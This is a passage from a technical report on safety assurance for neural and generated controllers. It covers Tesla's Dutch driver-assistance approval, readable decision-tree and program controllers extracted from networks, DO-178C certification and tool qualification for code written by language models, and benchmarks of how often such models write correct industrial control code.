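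Passing the track tests is weaker evidence of reliability than one might expect from the number of tests. The authority runs each basic test at least twice and repeats it once if one of the two runs fails, and the system must succeed in two runs. A system that succeeds with probability p passes with probability p²(3 − 2p), which is 97% for a system with a 90% success rate and 78% for one with a 70% success rate. The manufacturer must separately document a success rate of at least 90%, and the authority can add runs and vary the conditions. Even so, a system that fails one test in ten can qualify as having the capability it declares, which is tolerable only because a driver is there to step in.

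The driver in effect checks the network. Neither of RDW's public explanations mentions a rule-based program that supervises it. They emphasize sensors that monitor whether the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver ignores the warnings, the system hands back the steering and, if the driver still doesn't respond, brings the car to a controlled stop, according to The Next Web (2026). Drivers must also complete a tutorial and a quiz before they first use the system.

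In ISO 26262 terms, the argument depends on controllability, which may fall as the network gets better. According to the regulation, drivers watch a system less closely the more they trust it, and monitoring can detect only physical signs of inattention. A human checker can at least see the road directly, while a program that reads the network's list of obstacles cannot.

### How strong the evidence is

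By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. RDW does not define a relevant incident or say whether the system was active for the whole distance. If the claim is taken at face value, the 3/n rule puts the rate of such incidents, for the network and its drivers together, below one in 8 million kilometres. Dutch roads see roughly one death per 200 million vehicle-kilometres, so the distance driven is too short to show whether the system makes fatal crashes more or less likely.

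The comparison behind the approval has a similar weakness. RDW compared recent Teslas without the system with test vehicles that had it. If Tesla staff drove the test vehicles, they were probably more alert than ordinary owners. In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" and credited its strict driver monitoring. In June, it gave the same reason but claimed only that the system is "at least as safe".

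Tesla had also given RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers regard as misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to reopen the approval. RDW replied that it had verified Tesla's data and done extensive testing of its own, but outsiders cannot check this because the file contains trade secrets. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, asked for the evidence, particularly of any benefit beyond that of the emergency braking and lane-keeping systems already required in EU cars. In emails that Reuters obtained, Tesla pressed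 RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000, according to *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026).

One later change does concern a rule that anyone can read, which let the approved system exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November the authority agreed to Tesla's request to cut this margin to 10%. On a road with a limit of 80 km/h, the maximum falls from 120 km/h to 88 km/h. A few lines of ordinary code could enforce such a cap whatever the network proposes, provided the car knows the limit. Regulators could see and dispute the 50% figure, which they could not do with a tendency to speed encoded in the network's weights.

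Nearly a dozen other countries have followed with national approvals. Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, because regulators objected to the old name. EU-wide approval needs a majority vote of the member states, which may come on 15 December 2026, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). France intends to vote in favour, according to *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026). *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi) reports that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes first.

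### A safety case beside the standard

The public evidence suggests that Tesla's network reached European roads through a safety case separate from ISO 26262, rather than by satisfying the standard's methods for software units. A safety case is an assurance case, like the one for the ACAS Xu networks, whose main claim is that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence in Tesla's safety case consisted of an audit, track and road tests, a statistical comparison and monitoring, and the argument depended on the driver. Tesla may well have applied ISO 26262 to the computers, brakes and steering, and to the program that runs the network. But several of the unit-level methods could not have shown how the network drives, and nothing in the published account suggests that the approval depended on them.

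The safety case is about to become the official route to approval for cars without a supervising driver. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the forum's session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). They use a "competent and careful human driver" as the benchmark.

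The rules exist in two versions because countries regulate vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 serves countries with type approval. The UN secretariat expects it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News, although individual countries can still opt out. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries with self-certification, such as the United States. American manufacturers will therefore not need prior approval. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until July 2027.

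Under these rules, nobody in the car has to catch the network's mistakes, so a manufacturer can no longer count on controllability. The safety case has to show instead that the network rarely makes mistakes or that another part of the car will detect them in time. How much evidence is enough is open to interpretation. In November the forum received a draft guidance document on the structure of a safety case and the evidence for each requirement. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the document as applying to both versions.

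## Building controllers that people can read

Anyone can check and dispute a rule like the cap on a Tesla's speed margin. A transparent controller consists entirely of rules that people can read, such as a short program, a formula or a small decision tree. Engineers have long written such controllers by hand. For many tasks, though, the best known behaviour exists only as a trained network or a computed table, and nobody knows a short set of rules for it. Researchers have developed four ways to make a machine find such rules, and the result is called a generated controller. The main work on three of these methods dates from 2018 to 2021, while the fourth, which uses large language models, is still changing quickly.

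### A tree that copies a braking rule

A decision tree is a series of comparisons. Each decision node compares an input with a fixed number, and the result determines which node comes next. The path ends at a leaf, which contains the action. The braking checker described earlier makes a good test. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it brakes when the distance d to an obstacle, in metres, is less than

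0.5v + v²/16,

where v is the speed in metres per second. Suppose the car never exceeds 20 metres per second. A tree with three decision nodes can approximate the rule:

- If v is at most 10, brake when d is below 4.1.
- If v is above 10, brake when d is below 21.6.

The two distances are the correct limits at 5 and 15 metres per second, the middle of each speed band. Once the speed is split at 10, no other pair of distances produces fewer errors. Across all speeds up to 20 metres per second and all distances up to 100 metres, the tree agrees with the rule in about 96% of situations. It errs only near the boundary between braking and not braking:

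| Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Correct limit (m) | Rule | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 9.6 | Brake | Carry on |
| 12 | 20 | 15 | Carry on | Brake |
| 20 | 30 | 35 | Brake | Carry on |
| 20 | 60 | 35 | Carry on | Carry on |

The error in the third row could kill someone. At 20 metres per second, the tree does not brake until the obstacle is 21.6 metres away. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes act, and hits the obstacle at about 53 km/h.

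An engineer can make the tree safe by using the correct limit at the top of each band, 11.25 and 35 metres. The tree then never brakes too late, but just above 10 metres per second it brakes almost 24 metres too early. To brake at most one metre too early, it needs 35 speed bands and 69 decision nodes. A single node that can evaluate the formula reproduces the rule exactly. The size of a readable controller therefore depends heavily on which comparisons its nodes may contain.

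### Training a tree to imitate a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, presented a method called VIPER, which trains a decision tree to copy a neural controller. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the task by trial and error.
2. Let the network control the simulated system, and record each situation with the action it chose.
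3. Fit a tree to these examples, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would cost a lot.
4. Let the tree take control. Record the situations it gets into, together with the action the network would have chosen in each.
5. Add these examples to the others, fit a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 is necessary because a tree that makes a small mistake soon reaches situations the network never encountered, which the original examples don't cover. The weighting in step 3 keeps the tree small. In the video game Pong, the smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, including leaves, while a method without the weighting needed 7,967.

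| Task | Nodes in the tree | Score of tree and network | What the researchers proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 and 21 (maximum 21) | How far the inputs can change at five points before the move changes |
| Simplified Pong against a wall | 31 | 250 and 250 (maximum 250) | The tree never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole: balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 and 200 (maximum 200) | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps, in a simplified model |
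| Half-cheetah: making a simulated two-legged robot run | 9,757 | 4,014 and 4,189 | Nothing |

In the simplified Pong game, the 31-node tree had a perfect score in testing. Bastani and colleagues then combined the tree with the equations for the ball's movement and used a solver to search for a way the tree could lose. The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network does not lose from that position, so the copying probably introduced the fault, although the network may have others. The researchers used the example to find which part of the tree was responsible and added a node that chooses a safer move there. A second run of the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses, provided the ball's vertical speed stays above a minimum. Each check took less than five seconds.

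A network would be much harder to repair in this way. But the solver, rather than a reader, found the fault, even though 31 nodes fit on one page.

The researchers had no equations for full Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree wins. They could only check its robustness, which took under three seconds per point. For a comparable network, Reluplex needed between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the five points and timed out at the other. Network verifiers have become much faster since then, so the tree's speed advantage is probably smaller today. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) improved on VIPER's trees, showing that they do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

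### Searching for a short program near the network

A program can contain formulas and refer to past measurements, so it can be much shorter than a tree of fixed comparisons. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a car in a racing simulator. They also began by training a network, but then restricted the program's form with a template called a sketch. Their sketch allowed "if" statements that switch between PID controllers, a standard engineering tool that corrects an error according to its current size, its recent total and how fast it is changing.

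The search starts from the best of several programs that behave roughly like the network. It generates programs with a similar structure, tunes their numbers and selects the one whose outputs are closest to the network's. It runs this program for a lap and adds the situations the program encountered, with the network's responses to them, to the set used for comparison. These steps repeat until the program's score stops improving. When either the sketch or the added situations were left out, the search ran for twelve hours without finding a program that could complete a lap.

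One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the sensor's scale if the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. It uses only two of the 29 sensors, and a reader can see immediately that it does not account for bends ahead.

The programs were slower than the network. On the easier of two tracks, a lap took the program 61.6 seconds and the network 54.3. On the harder one, the times were 2 minutes 39 seconds and 1 minute 50. But the programs coped better with new conditions. On four tracks not used in training, the programs finished and the networks crashed. When two important sensors failed half the time on the easier track, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the network drove 21. A network trained on many tracks and with faulty sensors might have done better, so these results don't show that programs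 are always more robust.

Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved that the commands stay within fixed bounds, but the simulator already limits them to a much narrower range. Neither result shows that the car stays on the road. Proving that would require a model of the car and the track.

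*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) later used a simpler search to extract programs that swung up a pendulum almost as well as the network they copied.

### Shrinking a verified table

VIPER and program search produce approximate copies, so any proof has to come afterwards. Another approach is to start with a controller that already has a proof. For systems with a mathematical model and few inputs, some tools calculate a table of every safe action in each situation on a grid. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) is designed to turn such a table into a decision tree without losing the guarantee.

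The program tries many comparisons and chooses the one that best separates situations with different permitted actions. If half of the situations need heating and half do not, the ideal comparison puts each half on its own side. The program then repeats this on each side until all the situations at each leaf have the same permitted actions. The resulting tree permits exactly the same actions as the table in every situation.

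The tree can be much smaller if the program keeps only one safe action per situation. It can then stop splitting as soon as all the situations in a group share an action. One example is a building with ten rooms and two heaters, for which the table covers 26,244 situations. An exact tree had 8,648 decision nodes. By choosing the shared actions well, the program reduced it to three:

- Turn on the first heater if the second room is at or below 20.625 degrees.
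- Turn on the second heater if the fifth room is at or below 20.625 degrees.

The tree needs three nodes because it repeats the second comparison on both sides of the first. The verified controller is therefore a pair of thermostats, and the building needs temperature sensors in only two rooms.

*dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) uses a cruise control example to show that a smaller decision tree can be safe but useless. The controller must never let the car hit the one in front, but should also keep it close.

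| Form | Size | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Table | About 300,000 lines, 418 MB | Permits every safe action |
| Tree with simple comparisons | 987 nodes | The same |
| Tree with one safe action per situation | 3 nodes | Only slows down, to the minimum speed |
| Tree with formulas | 11 nodes | Permits every safe action |

An engineer, not the program, supplied the formulas in the 11-node tree. The first node calculates what would happen if the car in front braked as hard as it could while the controlled car accelerated for one time step and then braked. If enough distance remains, accelerating is safe. The next node makes the same calculation for holding speed. Like the formula in the braking example, these nodes replace hundreds of simple comparisons.

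Reading a small cruise control tree also exposed a bug in the mathematical model behind the table. Because of the bug, the tree made the car slow down when the car in front was far away. The guarantee was correct for the model, so no further proof about the controller would have revealed the bug.

Reducing the choices to one action preserves the guarantee if it only requires that something bad never happens, but can break a guarantee that the controller eventually reaches a goal. For instance, if the table permits both waiting and moving, a tree that always selects waiting never reaches the goal. Some tables also compress poorly. An aircraft controller with 2.1 million situations still needed more than 800,000 nodes.

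### Programs written by a language model

The search for racing programs needed a sketch because most random programs do nothing useful. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has seen so much human-written code that it tends to produce plausible programs without one. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, used such a model in a loop:

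1. An engineer writes a description of the task, a simple starting program and a function that scores performance in a simulator.
2. The language model receives two of the best programs so far and an instruction to improve on them.
3. The simulator runs each new program for 1,000 time steps and scores it.
4. The system discards programs that fail and stores good ones for later prompts. It keeps ten separate populations so that the search does not settle too early on one idea.

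The language model writes the controller during the search. The final controller is an ordinary program that runs without the model.

A run generated about 10,000 programs and took about ten hours on one graphics processor. In one task, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright although it is too weak to lift it directly. Let θ be the pendulum's angle from upright in radians and ω the speed at which the angle changes. The best program applies a force of

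−5θ − 0.9ω if θ is within 0.5 of upright, and full force in the direction of the swing otherwise.

It therefore builds up the swing and then balances the pendulum. The force is on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is the motor's maximum.

Bosio and Mueller did not compare the program with a network or prove that it keeps the pendulum upright, though they note that a stability analysis would be easy. Part of that analysis is a one-line calculation. They state that the motor has a sixth of the torque needed to lift the pendulum from horizontal. In units of the motor's maximum torque, gravity therefore pulls a slightly tilted pendulum over with about 6θ, but the program makes the motor push back with only 5θ. On these figures, the pendulum would fall. The program succeeded in simulation, so the motor is presumably somewhat stronger than stated, but the margin must be thin. Nobody could do such a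 check by looking at the weights of a network. It is still easy to make a mistake when checking the program, because the paper's formula for it has +5θ, which would push the pendulum over. The code is correct because an earlier line reverses the sign of the angle.

Language models are better at choosing a program's structure than its numbers. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, therefore replaced every number in a generated program with a placeholder and used a conventional optimiser to find good values. This raised the pendulum score from 533 to 591 out of 1,000. The improvement was larger for harder tasks. The score for a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, the Unitree A1, rose from 34 to 153. (A full score requires a speed of 10 metres per second, and the robot reached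 about 1.5.) In the new pendulum program, the number corresponding to 5 is 9.4, so the program passes the check above with a good margin.

All five programs in that study have fewer than 35 lines, but a careful reader will find odd things in them:

- A program that catches a ball in a cup tests whether an absolute value is greater than −12.071. Absolute values are never negative, so the test is always true and has no effect.
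- In the program for a two-legged runner, the variable "vel" contains positions, according to the program's own description of its inputs.
- A program for another four-legged robot adds random noise to its commands, so the same input can produce different outputs.

The language model wrote the names and comments, and the optimiser then changed the numbers without regard to either. Readable names can therefore mislead a reviewer about what the code does. In the 2024 study, however, reading the code helped Bosio and Mueller improve a ball-catching program. They found branches that could never run because their conditions tested for positions the cup could not reach. They removed these branches and added two lines that lower the cup when the ball is above it, which made the program catch the ball noticeably more often.

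Neither study measured how much performance is lost by making a controller readable, because neither included a neural controller. *Code to Control* (2026) compares programs written by a language model with neural networks on Atari games. The programs scored higher on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, even after the networks had trained for 20 million time steps. New versions of a program were not always better than the previous ones, so the search must score programs at every stage. Two other papers from early 2026, *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) and *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), take the same general approach. The language models in the two Berkeley studies had only 15 billion and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models are likely to have, so the results probably understate what is now possible.

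### Trees and diagrams for the collision-avoidance tables

Julian and colleagues found that decision trees small enough for existing avionics reproduced the ACAS Xu tables less accurately than a neural network did, although the tables seem well suited to decision trees because neighbouring situations mostly call for the same advice.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, copied the tables exactly using a related structure. A binary decision diagram is like a decision tree in which each node tests a single bit of the input, but it stores identical branches only once, which saves much space when the same pattern of advice recurs. The researchers encoded each situation in 30 bits and built one diagram for each of the five previous advisories.

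| Form | Storage per previous advisory | Agreement with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 944 MB | – |
| Nine neural networks | 0.5 MB | 92–99% where the table gives "clear of conflict", 57–70% where it advises a turn |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 100% |

The figures for turns make the networks look worse than they probably are. Julian and colleagues measured 90–94% agreement on turns for their large network, which compressed a table with 120 million grid points. The five tables in the new study have about 450 million, so some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tables. Boniol and colleagues also tested only five of the 45 networks. Jia and Rinard trained two networks on a table generated with open-source software, and the networks matched the table's advice in 96.9% and 98.5% of all situations.

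The diagram is exact, but it contains only the final advisory, not the scores, so it cannot combine the scores for several intruders as the real system does. Storing the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

A computer can check properties of the diagrams for every situation in the table, and because the diagrams copy the table exactly, the results apply to both. The researchers used this method to test the ten properties that Katz and colleagues had proposed for the networks. Property 8, which one of the networks violated, holds in the table, so that fault came from the network. But property 5, which requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, fails in two of the five tables. Property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time, also fails in two. Every counterexample was a real entry in the tables. As with property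 2, engineers have to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

The diagrams are therefore easy for a computer to check, but hardly readable. As C code, they take up about 1.5 million lines, which a reviewer would need more than 4,000 hours to read at ten seconds per line. The reviewer would also learn little from individual lines, because each tests one bit of a coded number rather than a distance or a speed. A better reason to trust this code is that the researchers ran it on every entry in the tables and got the right advisory each time.

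### When a tree is readable only in name

The same problem affects large decision trees. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that one can always list the comparisons that led a VIPER tree to an action, but that people cannot do the calculations themselves when the tree is deep.

An accident investigator who wants to know why the controller braked has to follow one path through the tree. That path has about nine comparisons in a balanced tree with 769 nodes, and only about 19 in one with 900,000 nodes. A reviewer who wants to know whether the controller is ever wrong, however, has to consider every leaf. The following table assumes one minute per leaf, which is optimistic for all but the simplest trees.

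| Tree | Nodes | Leaves | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating for ten rooms | 7 | 4 | 4 minutes |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 16 | 16 minutes |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | 6 hours |
| Cruise control, simple comparisons | 987 | 494 | 8 hours |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,879 | 81 hours |
| Aircraft, simple comparisons | 913,857 | 456,929 | Nearly 4 working years |

The estimate leaves out the hardest part, working out how the decisions interact over time. In simplified Pong, each move near the edge of the screen may look reasonable, but the fault appears only when the paddle reverses direction repeatedly.

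These papers contain little direct evidence about how much people can check. Verma and colleagues call interpretability a qualitative measure that experiments cannot easily demonstrate, and Bosio and Mueller leave user studies to future work. The researchers' own discoveries suggest that reading works for very small controllers. They noticed the unnecessary sensors, the bug in the cruise control model and the unreachable branches by reading controllers that fit on a page. None of the papers describes someone finding a fault by reading a tree with hundreds of nodes.

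Developers can often make a controller smaller by accepting worse performance. In Atari Pong, a VIPER tree with 31 nodes breaks even with its opponent, one with 127 nodes scores 20 out of 21, and a perfect score requires 769 nodes. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (2020) found a similar trade-off in programs that recognise animal behaviour. A simple program was inaccurate, while a deeper one matched a neural network but was harder to understand. A developer who needs the perfect score can keep the larger tree and rely on a solver, but the argument for its safety then depends on the solver's proof, as it does for a verified network. The tree may still be easier to prove things about and to repair than the network.

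### Where no short rule is known

Most of the controllers described here receive a few named quantities, such as a speed, an angle or a temperature. The Pong tree copied a network that plays from screen images, but the tree itself received only seven numbers extracted from those images, such as the positions of the ball and the paddle. Bastani and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable for safety-critical systems, partly because most proofs need a model in terms of such quantities anyway. Verma and colleagues likewise left images to future work.

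A decision tree could take an image as input, but each node would compare the brightness of one pixel with a fixed number. The runway-sign reader's images have 16,384 pixels, and if the sign moves a few pixels to the left, the results of many comparisons change even though the sign is the same. Nobody knows a short rule in terms of pixels that identifies a sign or a pedestrian, so a search would find nothing unless it allowed programs about as complicated as a network.

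Developers can instead have a network turn the image into a list of objects and a readable program decide what to do about them. Reviewers can check the program's decision for any list. But like the braking checker, the program cannot react to a pedestrian the network has missed.

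## Certifying control code written by a large language model

A program that takes a list of objects and decides whether to brake is ordinary code, even if a large language model wrote it. No objective in DO-178C depends on who wrote a program, except that someone other than its writer must do some of the checking. A developer can therefore apply the standard to a generated controller in the usual way, with requirements, trace links, reviews and tests. The open questions are how much of this work people can still do when a model writes code in seconds, and how much they can safely leave to the same model.

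### One generated rule on its way to approval

For the fuel alert, people write the requirements just as before, down to the low-level one: raise the alert if A (airborne) and either B (pressure low) or C (pump stopped) is true. An engineer gives this requirement to a language model, along with the names of the signals and the project's coding standard. The model returns one line:

alert := A and (B or C)

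The line then goes through the same steps as any other code:

1. The engineer stores the line and links it to its requirement. The developer must be able to rebuild the executable from the stored source code, but doesn't have to get the same line out of the model again.
2. A program checks the line against the coding standard. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) points out that DO-178C requires developers to define and follow such a standard, so they have to check generated code against it too. One example is MISRA C++, a set of rules for using C++ in critical systems.
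3. A reviewer who did not request the code compares it with the requirement.
4. A tester derives tests from the requirement, not from the code. Three true-or-false inputs have only eight combinations, so the tester can try them all.
5. An analyst measures structural coverage. Four well-chosen tests achieve MC/DC, just as they would if a person had written the line.

For a rule this small, the evidence is as good as for handwritten code. But a model may also add something that nobody requested. Suppose it returns

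alert := A and (B or C) and not TEST_MODE

perhaps because many alert programs include a switch for maintenance tests. If TEST_MODE is off during testing, all eight combinations of A, B and C give the right result. The tests also achieve decision coverage, the Level B measure, because the alert comes out both on and off. They fail MC/DC, because no pair of tests shows the effect of TEST_MODE. Below Level A, the developer depends on the reviewer to notice the extra condition. The developer must then delete it or write a derived requirement for it and report that to the safety engineers, who would ask what happens if the switch sticks in flight.

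Generated code also lacks a track record. No aviation authority appears to have announced approval of airborne code written by a language model. People and conventional tools wrote the software behind DO-178C's good safety record, which suggests that reviews and tests catch enough of their mistakes, but a language model may make different ones. A reviewer can ask a programmer why a condition is there. A model will also give a reason, but it writes that explanation afterwards, so the explanation isn't a record of how the code came about.

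### When the generator itself needs approval

DO-178C treats a code generator as a development tool, meaning one that could introduce errors into the airborne software, whereas a verification tool can only fail to find them. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that either kind of tool needs qualification under DO-330, a companion document to DO-178C, if a developer relies on its output without fully verifying it. The rigour required ranges from tool qualification level (TQL) 1, the strictest, to TQL-5, depending on the tool's role and the software's assurance level.

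| What the tool could do wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the developer also uses its result to skip other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-1, the tool's makers have to specify, trace, review and test it about as rigorously as Level A software. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) predicts that code generation by AI models will need the strictest category. The makers would then face all the problems of certifying a neural network, for a network vastly larger than those of ACAS Xu. They would also need an actionable specification for the tool, but nobody can state exactly what code is correct for every possible English-language requirement.

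Even a successful qualification would soon be out of date. According to the same paper, each new version of a tool needs requalification, which is slow and expensive. Developers who use a model over the internet may not know which version they have. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, a study of generated industrial code, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that the names of the hosted models they tested do not identify fixed versions.

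Suppliers see the same difficulty, including Wind River, which makes operating systems for avionics. In *AI-Based Tooling*, a workshop presentation, Wind River's Charrier (2026) asks how an AI tool was trained and whether anyone can estimate its error rate or explain how it reaches its decisions. Charrier concludes that a human must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. Charrier also objects that AI results are probabilistic, whereas qualified tools are expected to be predictable. This objection is weaker, because a fixed copy of a model with its random choices turned off should give repeatable answers, though they may still be wrong.

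Developers already use several kinds of code generator, and they justify relying on the output in different ways:

| Generator | What it translates | Why developers can rely on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Source code into executable code | Usually unqualified; developers test the executable, and at Level A they also check any code the compiler added |
| SCADE KCG, from Ansys | Diagrams with an exact meaning into C | Qualified for use up to Level A, so developers can skip much of the checking of the C code |
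| Embedded Coder, from MathWorks | Simulink models into C or C++ | Unqualified; a separate program, which developers can qualify, compares the code with the model |
| Large language model | Requirements in English into code | Unqualified; people have to review and test everything |

SCADE KCG's makers could qualify it because its input language has a limited number of constructs and a fixed rule for translating each. The Embedded Coder approach is a more useful precedent for language models, because a simpler program checks every result and the generator can therefore be arbitrarily complex. But the checking program needs a specification with an exact meaning to compare the code with, and an English sentence isn't exact enough. If a developer writes the fuel alert's requirement as a formula or an eight-row table, a program can check the code against it automatically.

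In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA applies the same principle to AI tools. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If an organisation relies on a tool's output for safety without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified, with more rigour where the risk is higher. The paper contributes to an international discussion and is not a rule, and it does not define "fully" or "independently". On a natural reading, "fully" means that spot checks are not enough and that someone must verify everything the model produces, including any tests and trace links.

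More detailed rules are being developed. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of the agency's work up to 2027. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) points to ISO 22440, a draft standard on functional safety and AI that has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

### How often models get control code right

The most detailed evidence comes from factory automation. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeats a short cycle called a scan, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. The fuel alert works in the same way.

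Chen and colleagues gave eight language models 301 programming tasks in Structured Text, a common PLC language. They ran each generated program alongside a reference program and compared all outputs after every scan. When the researchers simply asked for a program, 85% of the results compiled and 75% matched the reference throughout. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 84%. Results were much worse on tasks with longer reference programs:

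| Lines in the reference program | Compiled | Correct at every scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 91% | 87% |
| 21–40 | 89% | 80% |
| 41–80 | 73% | 55% |
| More than 80 | 73% | 49% |

A reviewer classified 157 cases in which a program written by one of five language models compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs. In 43 cases the program updated an output incorrectly, in 35 it had an arithmetic or boundary error, and in 25 it got the timing or the order of calls wrong. Most of the others involved resets, stored values, initial values or the detection of signal changes.

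One of these errors is easy to overlook. A shift register stores four bits, Q0 to Q3. At each step, every bit moves one place along and a new bit, D0, enters at the front. The reference program starts at the far end:

Q3 := Q2, then Q2 := Q1, then Q1 := Q0, then Q0 := D0

A program by GPT-4o made the same kind of assignments in the opposite order, beginning with Q0 := D0. This overwrote Q0 before its old value was copied, so the new bit ended up in all four positions. If the register holds 1111 and a 0 enters, the result should be 0111, but the program gives 0000. Each assignment looks right by itself. The four lines contain no decisions, so a single test covers them completely at any assurance level, and the program passes if that test shifts a 0 into 0000. In the researchers' test, a reset two scans later made the outputs agree again. If they had compared only the final outputs, they would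 have missed 98 of the 157 failures.

Chen and colleagues also built a system called CycleGen. The model first writes tests, then writes five versions of the program without seeing the tests. CycleGen tries to repair versions that do not compile and keeps the one that does best on the tests. This raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83%. Most of the gain seems to come from more programs compiling, because about 12% of those that compiled were wrong with or without CycleGen. However, CycleGen also got programs for some harder tasks to compile, which may hide an improvement on other tasks.

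*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generated programs get a job done by connecting them to simulated machines in 100 tasks and varying conditions such as how quickly the machines respond. In one example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper takes longer than that, even within its permitted range, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, so a reader who doesn't know how the gripper behaves could easily approve the program.

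GPT-5.5 had the following results when it wrote each program in one attempt:

| Difficulty | Moving equipment: success | Moving equipment: safety violations | Handling workpieces: success | Handling workpieces: safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: a single function | 73% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Medium: several functions in one job | 76% | 7% | 93% | 2% |
| Hard: independent jobs that share equipment | 16% | 65% | 28% | 32% |

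Success and safety are measured separately, so a program can finish its job and still break a safety rule on the way. Kim and colleagues also adapted four published methods that add steps such as compiler feedback, retrieval of example code or formal checks. None improved the results consistently. The simulated machines have not been compared with measurements from real ones, so the percentages are a better guide to the relative difficulty of the tasks than to accident rates.

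Success rates are probably higher today, because models newer than GPT-5.5 are available and developers can let them run and revise their code. Developers still have to check the programs, because they don't know in advance which ones are wrong.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A developer can also ask the language model for a program together with a proof. In Dafny, a programming language designed for this purpose, the programmer states what must be true when a piece of code finishes. A verifier then tries to prove that this holds for every permitted input, and rejects the program if it can't. The language model doesn't have to be reliable at writing proofs, because a sound verifier rejects faulty ones.

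For the shift register, the programmer would state that the new Q1 equals the old Q0, the new Q2 equals the old Q1, and so on. The verifier would reject GPT-4o's program immediately. For the fuel alert, a full statement of the result would be "alert equals A and (B or C)", which repeats the program. Proving that the two match adds little, since anyone who misplaced the bracket in one could misplace it in the other. A separate safety property is more useful, such as "if A is false, there is no alert". The faulty version "(A and B) or C" violates it whenever the pump is off on the ground.

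Models have become good at the proof work. In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) had models annotate existing programs with the hints that the verifier needs. With their method, Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced correct proofs for 86% of DafnyBench, the hardest of four test collections, compared with 70% without it. The method also prevents the model from changing a program's logic to make the proof easier. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was already old when the paper appeared, so current models may well do better.

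These results concern proofs for programs that already exist. Writing the program and its specification as well as the proof is a larger task, and the tests of it have been small. According to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), two earlier collections contain textbook exercises that average 19 lines. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a process for turning a description of an algorithm into a verified program, but people supervise the process and also test the program by running it.

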